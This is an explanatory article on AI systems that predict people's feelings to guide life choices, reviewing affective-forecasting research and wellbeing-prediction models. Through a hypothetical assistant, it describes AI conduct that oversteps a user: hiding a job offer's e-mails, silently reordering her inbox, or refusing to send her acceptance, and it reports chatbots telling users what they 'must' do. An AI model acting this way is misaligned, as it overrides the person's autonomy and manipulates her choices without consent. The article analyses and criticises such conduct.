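# Predicting how people will feel in order to guide their choices: benefits, paternalism and manipulation

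## What does it mean to guide choices by predicted feelings?

An affective forecast is a prediction of how a future event or choice will make someone feel. People make these forecasts routinely and often get them wrong. They might choose a flat by imagining Sunday mornings in it, or turn down a job because they picture the commute. Computers can now attempt such forecasts too, using what a person writes, does and reports about their mood. A guidance system is any system that predicts how a person will feel about several options and uses the predictions to influence their choice. It might only show a predicted score for each option, or it might hide the lowest-scoring option without telling the person.

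Suppose Mara has a job she likes in the city where she grew up, and a company abroad offers her one that pays 50% more. She has two weeks to answer. An assistant on her phone has access to her calendar and messages, and for the past year it has prompted her several times a day to record how she feels. She asks it which choice will make her happier, and it says staying will.

People already ask chatbots questions like Mara's. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users, and in roughly 6% of those the user asked what to do in their own life. Work and careers made up 26% of that group, and the examples include whether to take a job and whether to move halfway across the world. According to *Rozmowa z przyszłym „ja” zmienia decyzje.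 Tak działa nowy eksperyment z AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, one in three US adults has used a chatbot for help with a career decision.

Most of those conversations are requests for advice, with no explicit forecast of feeling, but some tools come closer to making one. The same article describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, with nearly 200 people who faced a hard decision. The researchers aged a picture of each participant by 30 years, animated it, and gave the person's questionnaire to a language model, which supplied plausible "memories" of the years in between. Someone choosing a profession could talk for a few minutes with a self who had become a doctor. An earlier tool from Pataranutaporn's team, Future You, gives each user only one older self. It has 60,000 users in 190 countries, according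 to Mint's *AI has shown me my future. Here’s what I’ve learned*. The social psychologist Anne Wilson warns in the Rzeczpospolita article that such tools can look credible while offering little concrete information. An avatar's memory of a happy life abroad is in effect an affective forecast, but users aren't told how often such forecasts are right.

### From data to influence

The assistant that showed Mara one sentence on a screen took four steps: it collected data about her, predicted her feelings under each option, applied a rule about which feeling counts, and influenced her choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) similarly divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, so that designers could decide which to automate and how far. Their list doesn't include choosing the goal. Here, the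 rule about which feeling counts is a separate step because people disagree about what the goal should be.

A system can collect data by asking people how they feel, as a mood-tracking app does, or by watching what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Dawn that observed the computer use of 12 people for at least four days each. A language model turns the raw record into plain observations. A second pass groups the observations and infers a motive behind each group, and further passes group the inferences. If someone switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour on keyboard shortcuts and drops a half-written outline, the inference is that they enjoy setting up systems more than using them. In a separate test, raters gave these inferences a mean of 1.17 for depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method.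 Mean accuracy was lower than the earlier method's, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Such inferences can be wrong because the same behaviour can come from different feelings. Mara's late-night work messages, for example, could come from dread or from enthusiasm.

To make its prediction, the assistant has a year of data on Mara's moods at home but none from abroad. It must estimate how she would feel abroad from other people's reports or general patterns, so its forecast is likely to be weakest for the option she knows least about. At the third step, a system can predict every feeling correctly and still advise her badly by serving a feeling other than the one she cares about most. When the assistant then tries to influence her choice, it can wrong her even with a sound forecast if it presses that forecast on her in a way she never agreed to or cannot see.

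### Which feeling counts

"Happier" has several meanings, and they can favor different choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separated two that economists had tended to treat as one. Decision utility is how much a person wants an option, as shown by what they choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster equally readily. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities, and someone who saw only his choices would conclude that the shocks do not matter.

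Kahneman and colleagues also gave a rule for adding experience up. Let u(t) be how good or bad Mara feels at moment t. Suppose that a neutral stretch of time adds nothing to the total, that feeling better at any moment never lowers it, and that differences between levels of feeling are meaningful quantities, so that raising two lives by the same amount for the same length of time leaves their ranking alone. Then the total ranks lives by the integral of momentary feeling over time:

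U = ∫ u(t) dt

This measure therefore ignores the order in which feelings occur. Three lonely months abroad followed by two contented years score the same as two contented years followed by three lonely months, even though many people would prefer the first.

People can remember an experience differently from how it felt at the time. Kahneman and colleagues report a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly selected half. The added minute was mildly uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before. Those patients later rated the whole procedure as less bad. Retrospective ratings track the average of the worst moment and the last moments, and the length of the experience has almost no effect on them. So an assistant that learns from Mara's recollections of past jobs may rank her options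 differently from one that learns from her moods at the time, even if both are programmed correctly.

Life satisfaction and regret are two more measures that matter for a choice like Mara's. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Regret is the painful judgment that another available choice would have been better. Koon (2025) writes in *A Beautiful Mind* that people imagine regret before choosing, when they consider the possibilities, and feel it afterwards, when they ask what would have happened otherwise. Koon adds that people may be more prone to regret when they cannot justify what they did, for instance because they followed a model that nobody could explain to them. If so, the way the assistant advises Mara could change the regret it is trying to predict.

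Suppose the assistant predicts that Mara's average daily mood will be 7 out of 10 at home and 6 abroad. It predicts that her life satisfaction will be 7 at home and 8 abroad, because she trained for the post, and that she is more likely to regret staying than going. "You will be happier if you stay" is then true of her daily mood but false of her life satisfaction. The assistant's answer depends on which measure its developers chose, and Mara may not know that they made a choice.

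Data cannot settle which measure should take priority, because that depends on a theory of wellbeing. Kahneman and colleagues confined their analysis to situations where a separate value judgment has already identified experienced utility as a relevant standard, and said that this leaves out some human outcomes.

### Autonomy, paternalism, nudges and manipulation

Four further terms describe what influence can do to the person on the receiving end.

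Autonomy is a person's capacity to choose by their own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are really their own, from the freedom to act on those desires.

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for their own good, without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will benefit them.

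A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the idea. Their standard examples include a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out and a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often by staying hidden. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no agreed definition, partly because nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though they are obvious.

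The categories overlap. Mara asked for a forecast, so she consented to hearing one, and a plain answer is not paternalism. If the assistant hid the foreign company's e-mails to spare her a lonely year, it would meet all three conditions for paternalism and, on most accounts, would also be manipulating her. Evidence that people misjudge their own happiness does not by itself justify paternalism or manipulation. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their findings were meant to defeat one argument against paternalism, the claim that people generally know what is good for them. They considered the value of freedom and the risk of abuse better arguments against it.

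### Degrees of influence

A well-known scale for government action of this sort in public health is the "intervention ladder" from *Public health* (2007), a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. Hampshire County Council's *The Ladder of Intervention* reproduces its eight rungs, which are, from lowest to highest, doing nothing or monitoring, providing information, enabling a choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice, and eliminating it. Policies on higher rungs are more intrusive and need stronger justification.

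A guidance system has a shorter scale, from weakest to strongest:

| Degree of influence | What Mara's assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Answering when asked | Give her its forecast for both options because she requested it |
| Recommending | Advise her to turn the post down |
| Setting a default | Draft a refusal and send it on Friday unless she cancels |
| Silently reordering options | Push the foreign company's messages down her inbox and move local vacancies up |
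| Blocking an option | Refuse to send her acceptance |

The Nuffield ladder has no separate rung for secrecy, but secrecy matters a good deal here. Silent reordering ranks above a default because it is hidden, even though both leave every option open. Mara can see the draft refusal and delete it, but she cannot object to a ranking she does not know about.

Mood-tracking apps belong at the bottom of the scale, or just below it when they only chart what the user has entered. Their forerunner is experience sampling, a research method in which a beeper prompts people to record how they feel at that moment. An app that shows Mara her mood is low on Sundays moves up a degree once it also tells her what to do about it.

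Chatbots can fall under either of the first two degrees, and their makers have had to decide how far they should go. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) sets the aim of "guiding—not deciding" in personal matters. For example, it says that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. Koon similarly distinguishes tools that "recommend and defend" a conclusion from tools that organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. Practice can differ from the policy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes exchanges in which the AI told people what they "should" and "must" do about dating and careers.

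Recommenders, the programs that pick the next video or post, work mainly at the fourth degree. They rank options without being asked, and users seldom see the ones ranked lowest. Most are guidance systems only in a loose sense. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual practice is still to optimise for clicks, likes and time spent, and that research has found this can significantly lower users' utility. A click is evidence of decision utility. Using clicks to infer how people feel is like watching the amnesic patient reach for the faulty toaster and concluding that he has no objection to it.

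Other proposals fall in the middle of the scale. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues for AI "choice engines" that would help people avoid choices that leave their future selves worse off, while still leaving them free to choose. The most familiar forms of blocking are mostly ones the user has requested, such as a timer that locks an app after an hour. Mara may resent such a lock in the evening, but it differs from a block imposed on her because she set it herself.

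The scale describes the means of influence but gives little indication of the size of the effect. One sentence from an assistant Mara trusts might settle her decision, while a default she can cancel with a tap might not affect it at all. Moving up the scale also doesn't always reduce her autonomy. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Nuffield version for assuming that people are most autonomous when left alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can increase or reduce autonomy. For example, if the assistant tells Mara without being asked that her visa would not let her partner work, it intrudes more than if it had waited for a question, but she is better able to choose for her own reasons.

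## How badly do people predict their own feelings?

Before Mara asked her assistant for a forecast, she predicted that she would be lonely abroad for a year or more and would enjoy the extra money for just as long. Her assistant can improve on her prediction only if predictions like hers tend to be wrong in ways that a system could correct. Psychologists have tested such predictions since the 1990s, and their best-known finding is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

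People usually predict correctly whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They know that a pay rise will please them and that a break-up will hurt. Their errors are about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, and later research has found some of these errors to be considerably smaller than first estimated.

### The first studies

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas to imagine winning or being denied tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times over the next ten years. The researchers then surveyed 67 people who had already won or been denied tenure at the university, asking how happy they were now.

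The forecasters expected their happiness to average 3.42 in the first five years after being denied tenure, but people who had been denied it within the past five years reported 4.71. For years six to ten, the forecast (4.97) was close to the reports (5.23). The forecasters also overestimated how happy they would be after winning tenure, predicting 5.90 for the first five years, while people who had recently won it reported 5.24.

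Only seven people had received a recent refusal, however, and none of them had made the forecasts. Gilbert and colleagues noted that academics who dread refusal most may work hardest to avoid it, so the people who are refused may be the ones who minded least. Their larger comparison, on student romances, has the same weakness. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. The 36 students who had split up within the past two months, some of whom had presumably ended the relationship themselves, reported 5.42, about the same as students who had never split up.

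To get around this, the team followed the same people through an event they could not control, the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They questioned 57 voters outside a polling station and reached 25 of them a month later. The losing candidate's supporters had predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 but reported 5.33, slightly higher than before the vote. The winner's supporters predicted their own happiness about correctly. Across all three studies, the bias was substantial for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 means no bias) and close to zero for good ones (0.12 at most).

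### Why the forecasts go wrong

*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) summarises how researchers think people predict their feelings. People imagine the event, have a small emotional reaction to it, and base the forecast on that reaction and their present circumstances. The forecast can go wrong because the imagined scene leaves something out, or because their present circumstances skew it.

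When people imagine a future event, the most obvious thing they leave out is the rest of their lives. Psychologists call this focalism. In an example from Wilson and Gilbert (2005), a football fan imagining the day after a big win thinks about the win and forgets the deadlines at work and the car that needs fixing. The fan therefore overestimates how much of the day they will spend thinking about football, and so how much the win will improve their mood.

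*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested whether thinking about an ordinary day changes how fans expect to feel after a game. About two months before a game, some of 27 student fans, chosen at random, estimated how many hours they would spend on classes, friends, meals and other activities on a particular day that week. The other fans predicted that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale. Their team won, and they were 0.14 points below it. The fans who did the exercise predicted a gain of only 0.08 and reported a drop of 0.54. The sample was tiny, and the difference in error between the two groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard. However, another part of the research supports the idea that students mostly have other things on their minds after a game. When students listed what they had been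 thinking about on the Mondays and Tuesdays after games, 3 of 283 answers mentioned football.

When people imagine how an event will make them feel, they also overlook their own ability to cope. After a disappointment, they look for ways to make it hurt less, such as telling themselves that the hiring panel was biased or that the job was dull anyway. Gilbert and colleagues called these habits the "psychological immune system" and used "immune neglect" for the failure to allow for them. Rationalising works best when people don't notice themselves doing it, which may be why they leave it out of their predictions.

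In one experiment, students applied for a $25 job, and all were rejected. Some believed that one business student would decide alone, using questions with little bearing on the work. Others believed that three judges would use relevant questions and reject them only if all three independently agreed. Both groups predicted that they would be about 2 points less happy on a ten-point scale ten minutes after a rejection. Those rejected by three judges were 1.26 points less happy. Those rejected by one judge were as happy as when they arrived, because the verdict was easy to dismiss. Focalism cannot explain that difference, since nothing else of note happened in those ten minutes.

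People with a long illness have time to adapt to it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, describes a comparison of healthy people with patients on haemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients' average mood was 0.7 and the healthy group's was 0.8. Both groups overestimated how much their health affected their mood. Healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and patients predicted that theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

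Projection errors come from the forecaster's present state. In projection bias, people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. In an empathy gap, they mispredict how they will behave in a different state of mind. Someone who shops for the week while hungry buys too much because they judge their appetite for the coming days by their current hunger. If Mara decides about the job on a miserable Sunday evening, her mood may make life in the foreign city seem gloomy, and she may not adjust enough for the fact that the mood will pass.

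Each cause produces a different pattern of error. Focalism makes people overestimate their reactions to both good and bad events, while immune neglect makes them overestimate only their reactions to bad ones. Projection can make them overestimate or underestimate, depending on how they feel when they make the prediction.

### Did the questions create the bias?

Linda Levine, Heather Lench and two colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had produced part of the impact bias themselves. In most studies, people imagined an event and then predicted how happy they would be "in general" some time later. When the time came, the researchers asked how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the earlier team checked how people understood the first question, most thought it asked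 how they would feel when they thought about the event, because they had just imagined it. A person could predict that feeling perfectly and still appear to have overestimated, because the later question was about their happiness in general.

A 2012 meta-analysis found that people reliably overestimated the strength of their feelings only when researchers asked how they felt in general and let time pass after the event. People were far more accurate when they predicted how strongly they would feel about the event itself and later reported on exactly that.

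Gilbert and colleagues answered a version of this objection in 1998. They wrote that forecasters who don't realise their minds will be on other things are making a genuine error, called focalism. Their job experiment also counts against the objection, because the rejection was only minutes old and participants were unlikely to have forgotten it.

Both sides appear to be partly right. When researchers clearly asked for a prediction of overall mood, overestimation fell but did not disappear, so misreading the question explains some of the classic gap and a real error in prediction explains the rest. The misreading may matter outside the laboratory too. Mara might ask herself how she will feel about being away from her family, then treat the answer as a prediction of her overall mood abroad.

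Lench and colleagues later separated three things that research on the impact bias had combined: how intense an emotion is, how often it comes, and how much the event changes a person's overall mood. They followed 643 students awaiting an exam grade and 706 US citizens through the 2016 presidential election. People predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or mood, and the overestimate for mood grew over time. In further experiments, people made errors about intensity when the event came to seem more or less important, and about frequency when they thought about the event more or less often than before.

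Patel and Urry tabulated studies from the past few years and found overestimates, underestimates and forecasts with no significant error. Some of the underestimates still reflect the old bias of overestimating how much an event will affect us. In one of the election studies in their table, people whose candidate lost had underestimated how much positive emotion they would feel, so the defeat hurt less than they expected.

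Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to name something that was almost certain to happen to them in four weeks' time, such as signing for a new home or having dinner at a mother-in-law's house. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), they predicted an average of 6.99 and reported 7.49 on the day. Both pleasant and unpleasant events turned out better than predicted, and the gap was wider for unpleasant ones. The result for pleasant events doesn't fit the impact bias, which implies that they would turn out less good than predicted.

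### Intensity, frequency and duration

In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) studied US medical students facing a choice about as weighty as Mara's. Students rank the hospital training programmes, or residencies, they would like to join, the programmes rank the students, and a central service matches them. The match determines where each student will spend the next three to seven years. After submitting their rankings, 178 students predicted how they would feel on an evening in the week after the match results came out, then reported how they actually felt that evening.

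The students' forecasts of how intensely happy they would be about the result were off by an average of 0.89 points on a scale from 1 to 9. Their forecasts of how often they would feel happy about it were off by an average of 1.12 points on the same scale. They did worst at predicting how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood, with an average error of 1.62 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Overall, they neither overestimated nor underestimated intensity, but they slightly overestimated frequency. They also expected to be happy for 69% of the day but were happy for 62%.

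Three months into their residencies, the students who had predicted intensity more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes, even after allowing for how highly they had ranked them. The study cannot establish that good forecasters choose better, because the students made these forecasts after submitting their rankings, and the forecasts were about the week of the announcement rather than life in the hospital. The whole statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in satisfaction. Students who predicted frequency less accurately were also more satisfied. Carlson and colleagues suggest this may be because optimists expect too much happiness and tend to be satisfied.

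How the students made their rankings may matter more for a guidance system. They said that intensity had counted for more than frequency or duration. Carlson and colleagues see this as encouraging, since people rely on the forecasts they make best. But they also cite research in which life satisfaction was more closely related to how often people felt happy than to how intensely they felt it. If frequency does matter more to how people later rate their lives, they may be giving it too little weight when they choose, in favor of intensity, which they predict well.

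### Regret

Regret differs from mood because it depends on comparing an outcome with its alternative. Suppose the assistant is right that Mara's mood would average 7 at home and 6 abroad. If she stays, she will be in a better mood than if she had gone, but she will regret staying if she becomes convinced that she would have been an 8 abroad. If she goes and believes that home would have been a 5, she will have no regret, even though her mood is worse. A system that minimised her regret could therefore recommend the option that makes her feel worse. It could also reduce her regret without improving her life, by making sure she never heard how the other option might have turned out.

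People seem to overestimate regret as well. Gilbert and three colleagues reported in *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004) that subway riders greatly overestimated how much more they would regret missing a train narrowly than missing it by a wide margin. The researchers attributed this to people being better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. Every study in Patel and Urry's table that measured regret found that people had overestimated it.

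Fear of regret makes reversible choices attractive. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested whether being able to reverse a choice makes people happier with it. Harvard students learned to print photographs, then each kept one of two favourite prints and gave up the other. Some students could swap within the next few days and others could not. Those who could swap ended up liking their print less, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could not, although only one student asked to exchange. The difference remained about a week later, when the chance to swap had gone. Students who only predicted their feelings did not expect the option to make any difference.

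The students with a final choice might have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment with art posters in which they told students whether the choice was final only after they had made it. Within 15 minutes, students with a final choice liked their poster more than before, while students who could exchange theirs did not. When the researchers described the experiment to 89 other students, about two-thirds said they would rather be in the version that let them change their minds.

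The proposed reason is immune neglect again. People start to see the good side of a choice once they are stuck with it, but keep looking for faults while they can still change it. The Happier Lives Institute reports a more serious case. Among patients whose surgeons had rerouted the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, those with a reversible operation were less satisfied with their lives than those with a permanent one.

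Suppose Mara's employer offers to hold her old job for a year. The offer would calm her fear of regret, but it might also make her enjoy the new job less. It could still be a good offer. Gilbert and Ebert's students were choosing between two prints they had made or two posters they could see. Gilbert and Ebert add that being able to reverse a decision may well be worthwhile when people know little about an option and could make a dreadful mistake, such as when choosing a job, a home or a marriage partner.

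### How much is left to correct

The studies used different scales, but dividing each average gap by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| What people predicted | Direction of the error | Gap as share of scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness two months after a break-up | Expected to feel worse | 26% | Gilbert and colleagues |
| Happiness in the five years after a tenure refusal | Expected to feel worse | 22% | Gilbert and colleagues |
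| Mood as a haemodialysis patient | Expected to feel worse | 28% | Happier Lives Institute |
| Happiness the day after a team's win | Expected to feel better | 20% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Quality of life a year after a kidney transplant | Expected a bigger gain | 10% | Happier Lives Institute |
| Share of a day spent happy after a residency match | Expected more | 7% | Carlson and colleagues |
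| Intensity of happiness about the match | Almost none | 1% | Carlson and colleagues |

The largest gaps between predicted and actual feelings come from small samples, from general questions of the kind that Levine and Lench criticised, or from comparisons between different people. The smallest come from students who nearly all welcomed their result. For a major life event, the average error is probably somewhere in between, larger for bad outcomes than for good ones and larger for lasting mood than for the strength of a feeling.

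Averages also hide individual mistakes. The medical students' forecasts of intensity were almost unbiased on average, but some were too high and others too low, and the typical student was off by 11% of the scale. A system could correct a shared bias by moving everyone's forecast towards their usual mood, but it would need information about the particular person to correct the remaining errors.

Not every error changes a choice. Christophe and Hansenne distinguish absolute accuracy (how far a forecast misses) from relative accuracy (whether forecasts and feelings rise and fall together). A meta-analysis they cite found that people's absolute accuracy is poor but their relative accuracy is reasonably good. If Mara expects her mood to be an 8 at home and a 3 abroad, but it would really be a 7 and a 6, she has exaggerated the difference but ranked the options correctly. Her mistake matters once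 she weighs mood against something else. For example, she might give up a career abroad to avoid a five-point drop in mood that would really be a one-point drop.

People can also rank options wrongly when they give too much weight to whatever differs most visibly between them. According to the Happier Lives Institute, students awaiting random assignment to a dormitory expected its physical features to affect their happiness more than its social life, even though, when asked directly, they said social life mattered more. The dormitories differed a lot in their physical features but not in their social life. Mara could likewise give too much weight to the salary.

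Experience does not reliably correct these errors. The kidney patients expected their quality of life to rise by 25 points out of 100 and reported a gain of 15, but afterwards they remembered their life before the operation as worse than they had rated it at the time, which made the gain look bigger than it was. Some exaggeration in forecasts may also be useful. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people use dire forecasts to frighten themselves into working harder. A student who knew how quickly she would get over a failed exam might not revise for it.

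Toning down every forecast would make some predictions worse. People adapt to many physical disabilities better than they expect, but the Happier Lives Institute describes research in which respondents wrongly thought that people adapt more readily to depression than to paraplegia. Chronic pain can also do more damage over the years than its intensity on any one day suggests.

Mara can probably predict that she would miss her family if she moved abroad, and how intensely. She is more likely to be wrong about how many months the loneliness would last, how much of an ordinary day it would fill, and what she would do about it. People who have already moved abroad can report on all of these. Using their reactions to predict one's own is called surrogation.

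## Can a system predict a person's feelings better than the person can?

Computers are well suited to surrogation. Mara can ask two or three people how moving abroad turned out, while a system can draw on thousands of reports and pick the ones from people who resemble her. Most systems that predict feelings work this way, though some use the person's own past moods instead.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and three colleagues ran two experiments on surrogation, which means using another person's reaction to predict your own. In the first, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some read the man's profile and saw his photograph, while others knew only how much a woman they had never met had enjoyed her date with him. In the second, 88 students wrote a story and expected someone to sort them into one of three personality types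 based on it. Everyone got the unflattering type. Half had predicted their reaction after reading full descriptions of the types, and half knew only how another student had felt about getting that type. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the stranger's report halved the prediction error for the speed date and cut it by 63% for the personality type.

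People doubted the method even after it had worked for them. Three-quarters of the women thought the profile and photograph would have given them the better forecast, and 84% said they would for a future date. In Harvard University's *Do you know what makes you happy?*, Gilbert attributes this to a mistaken belief that people are remarkably different from one another. Mara might distrust a forecast based on other people's lives for the same reason, whether or not it was accurate.

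Sometimes she would be right to. In extracts that Bownds (2009) reprints in a blog post, the researchers write that surrogation predicts feelings better than imagination when people's reactions differ little and their imaginations err a lot, and worse when the opposite is true. They add that nobody knows which case is more typical of everyday life. Most people probably react similarly to a five-minute date or a mild insult, but reactions to emigrating vary far more. Gilbert told Lambert, in *Pleasure by Proxy*, that the other person's experience must be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. So Mara would learn more from someone who lives abroad now than from someone who came home ten years ago.

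A computer can forecast a person's feelings by averaging other people's reactions to the same event. Suppose those reactions have a standard deviation of s. If Mara uses one random stranger's reaction as her forecast, her error has a standard deviation of about 1.41s, because her own reaction and the stranger's both vary. If she uses the average of n strangers, the error's standard deviation is s√(1 + 1/n), or 1.02s for 25 strangers. After that, more strangers hardly help. To do better, the system has to find people whose reactions are closer to hers, which requires identifying the facts about a person that predict how they feel.

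### Life satisfaction from survey data

Large surveys give the best evidence on which facts those are. In *Machine Learning in the Prediction of Human Wellbeing* (2023), Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues used answers from more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the United States. They fitted their models to 80% of the people and tested them on the other 20%. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model accounts for, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect.

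With the usual facts, such as age, income, health, marital status and employment, R² was between 0.10 and 0.14. The researchers then gave the models nearly everything in the surveys, about 450 variables in the German and British ones. The best method, gradient boosting, reached an R² of between 0.24 and 0.32. It builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Ordinary linear regression was only slightly worse, so the extra variables improved the predictions more than the choice of method did. Gentile, Bia and colleagues, in *What Makes a Satisfying Life?* (2025), found something similar in a British survey, where machine learning made no major difference with a few variables and a modest one with many.

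No model could reach an R² of 1, because people's answers are partly noise. When the same people rate their life satisfaction on two occasions, their answers correlate at only 0.59. Oparina and colleagues treat that figure as the highest R² a model could reach, which means the best models explain about half of what is explainable. Even so, an R² of 0.3 makes the typical error only 16% smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average for everyone.

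These models also predict something that most people can report themselves. Mara can tell how satisfied she is with her life at home without a model that uses 450 variables. Oparina and colleagues deliberately left out direct measures of wellbeing, such as happiness and mental health, so an assistant with Mara's mood records would probably predict her satisfaction at home better than their models would, but those records don't cover life abroad.

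### Language models as forecasters

A language model can make a similar forecast from a written description, without any survey data to learn from. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, reports that the models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. The average error was 1.37 for a linear regression fitted to part of the survey. The regression had the advantage of having seen how other respondents answered, but a real system could have that advantage too.

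The language models gave too much weight to education, unemployment and poor health, and too little to income and to how free people felt. They were least accurate for people who were dissatisfied with their lives. They also made countries look too much alike. After adjusting for things like income and health, average life satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 above, but the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point. They underestimated how satisfied people were in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

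Pataranutaporn and colleagues trace these errors partly to training text, which comes mostly from rich, well-connected countries, and partly to the models' reliance on similar wording. To test the second idea, they showed the models invented research papers that linked one of two absurd habits, such as hearing unicorn voices every day and having a dinosaur companion, to high life satisfaction and the other to low. They then described people with habits that were not in the papers and whose wording fell between the two. Three of the four models gradually changed their predictions as the wording moved from one habit towards the other. In another test, telling Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa improved its predictions there but also changed its predictions for Latin America. The researchers concluded that such models should not replace asking people how they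 feel.

Those were small models from 2024 and early 2025. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using survey answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries. In the survey, each step up a ten-step income ladder went with 0.22 points more life satisfaction. The newer models predicted 0.24 to 0.28 points, slightly overstating a link that the older ones understated. Their predictions still varied too little. Among people on the same income step, the standard deviation was 2.17 for real answers but 0.86 to 1.64 for the models' predictions, which is 24% to 60% lower.

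Bunching can be appropriate, because a forecaster who can explain only 30% of the variation should make predictions with about 55% of the real spread. Anything wider would be guesswork. By that rough standard, GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, with 60% less spread than the survey, were bunched a little too closely. Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions had 24% less spread than the survey. To justify that, the model would need to explain about 58% of the variation, which is almost the ceiling that Oparina and colleagues use. But a bunched forecast will almost never give a 3 or a 10, so Mara can't use it to foresee the outcome she fears most.

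A fuller profile might improve predictions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared simulations of people based only on demographic facts with simulations that also used their interviews and survey answers. For personal traits, the fuller simulations closed 59% of the gap in correlation between the demographic simulations and the people's own consistency. But they were no better at predicting what people did in economic games, where none of the prompted simulations predicted better than the sample average did.

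A model can also have a low average error while having learned very little about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. In many set-ups, their answers stayed close to what the average person would say. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. An average answer produces small errors for most people, because most people are near the average, but it is of little use to anyone who isn't.

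### Forecasting mood over hours and days

Mood is easier to study than life satisfaction because researchers can check a forecast within hours. The results depend heavily on what they compare the forecast with.

In one part of a 2026 contest called SemEval Task 2, teams of researchers predicted how a person's mood would change from one diary entry to the next. The diarists were US service workers who wrote a short essay or a list of feeling words, then rated their mood from 0 to 4 for pleasantness and from 0 to 2 for energy. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first of 14 in that part. The system's predicted changes in pleasantness had a correlation of 0.675 with the changes in the diarists' own ratings.

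For comparison, a simple formula that used only the person's previous score reached 0.615. Someone who has just reported an unusually good mood will probably report a more ordinary one next time, so even a crude rule can predict much of the change. The winning system had an average error of 1.12 points, against 1.17 for the formula. The system used recent ratings and what it had learned about each person, but left out the diary text because including it made the forecasts worse. The team also prompted a language model to make the forecast, but it did not beat the formula on the development data.

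Language models did much better at recognising the mood someone was in when they wrote. On that task, the team's system correlated at 0.667 with people's own ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.557 for the organisers' baseline. An assistant that reads Mara's messages might therefore describe her mood today convincingly but predict tomorrow's poorly.

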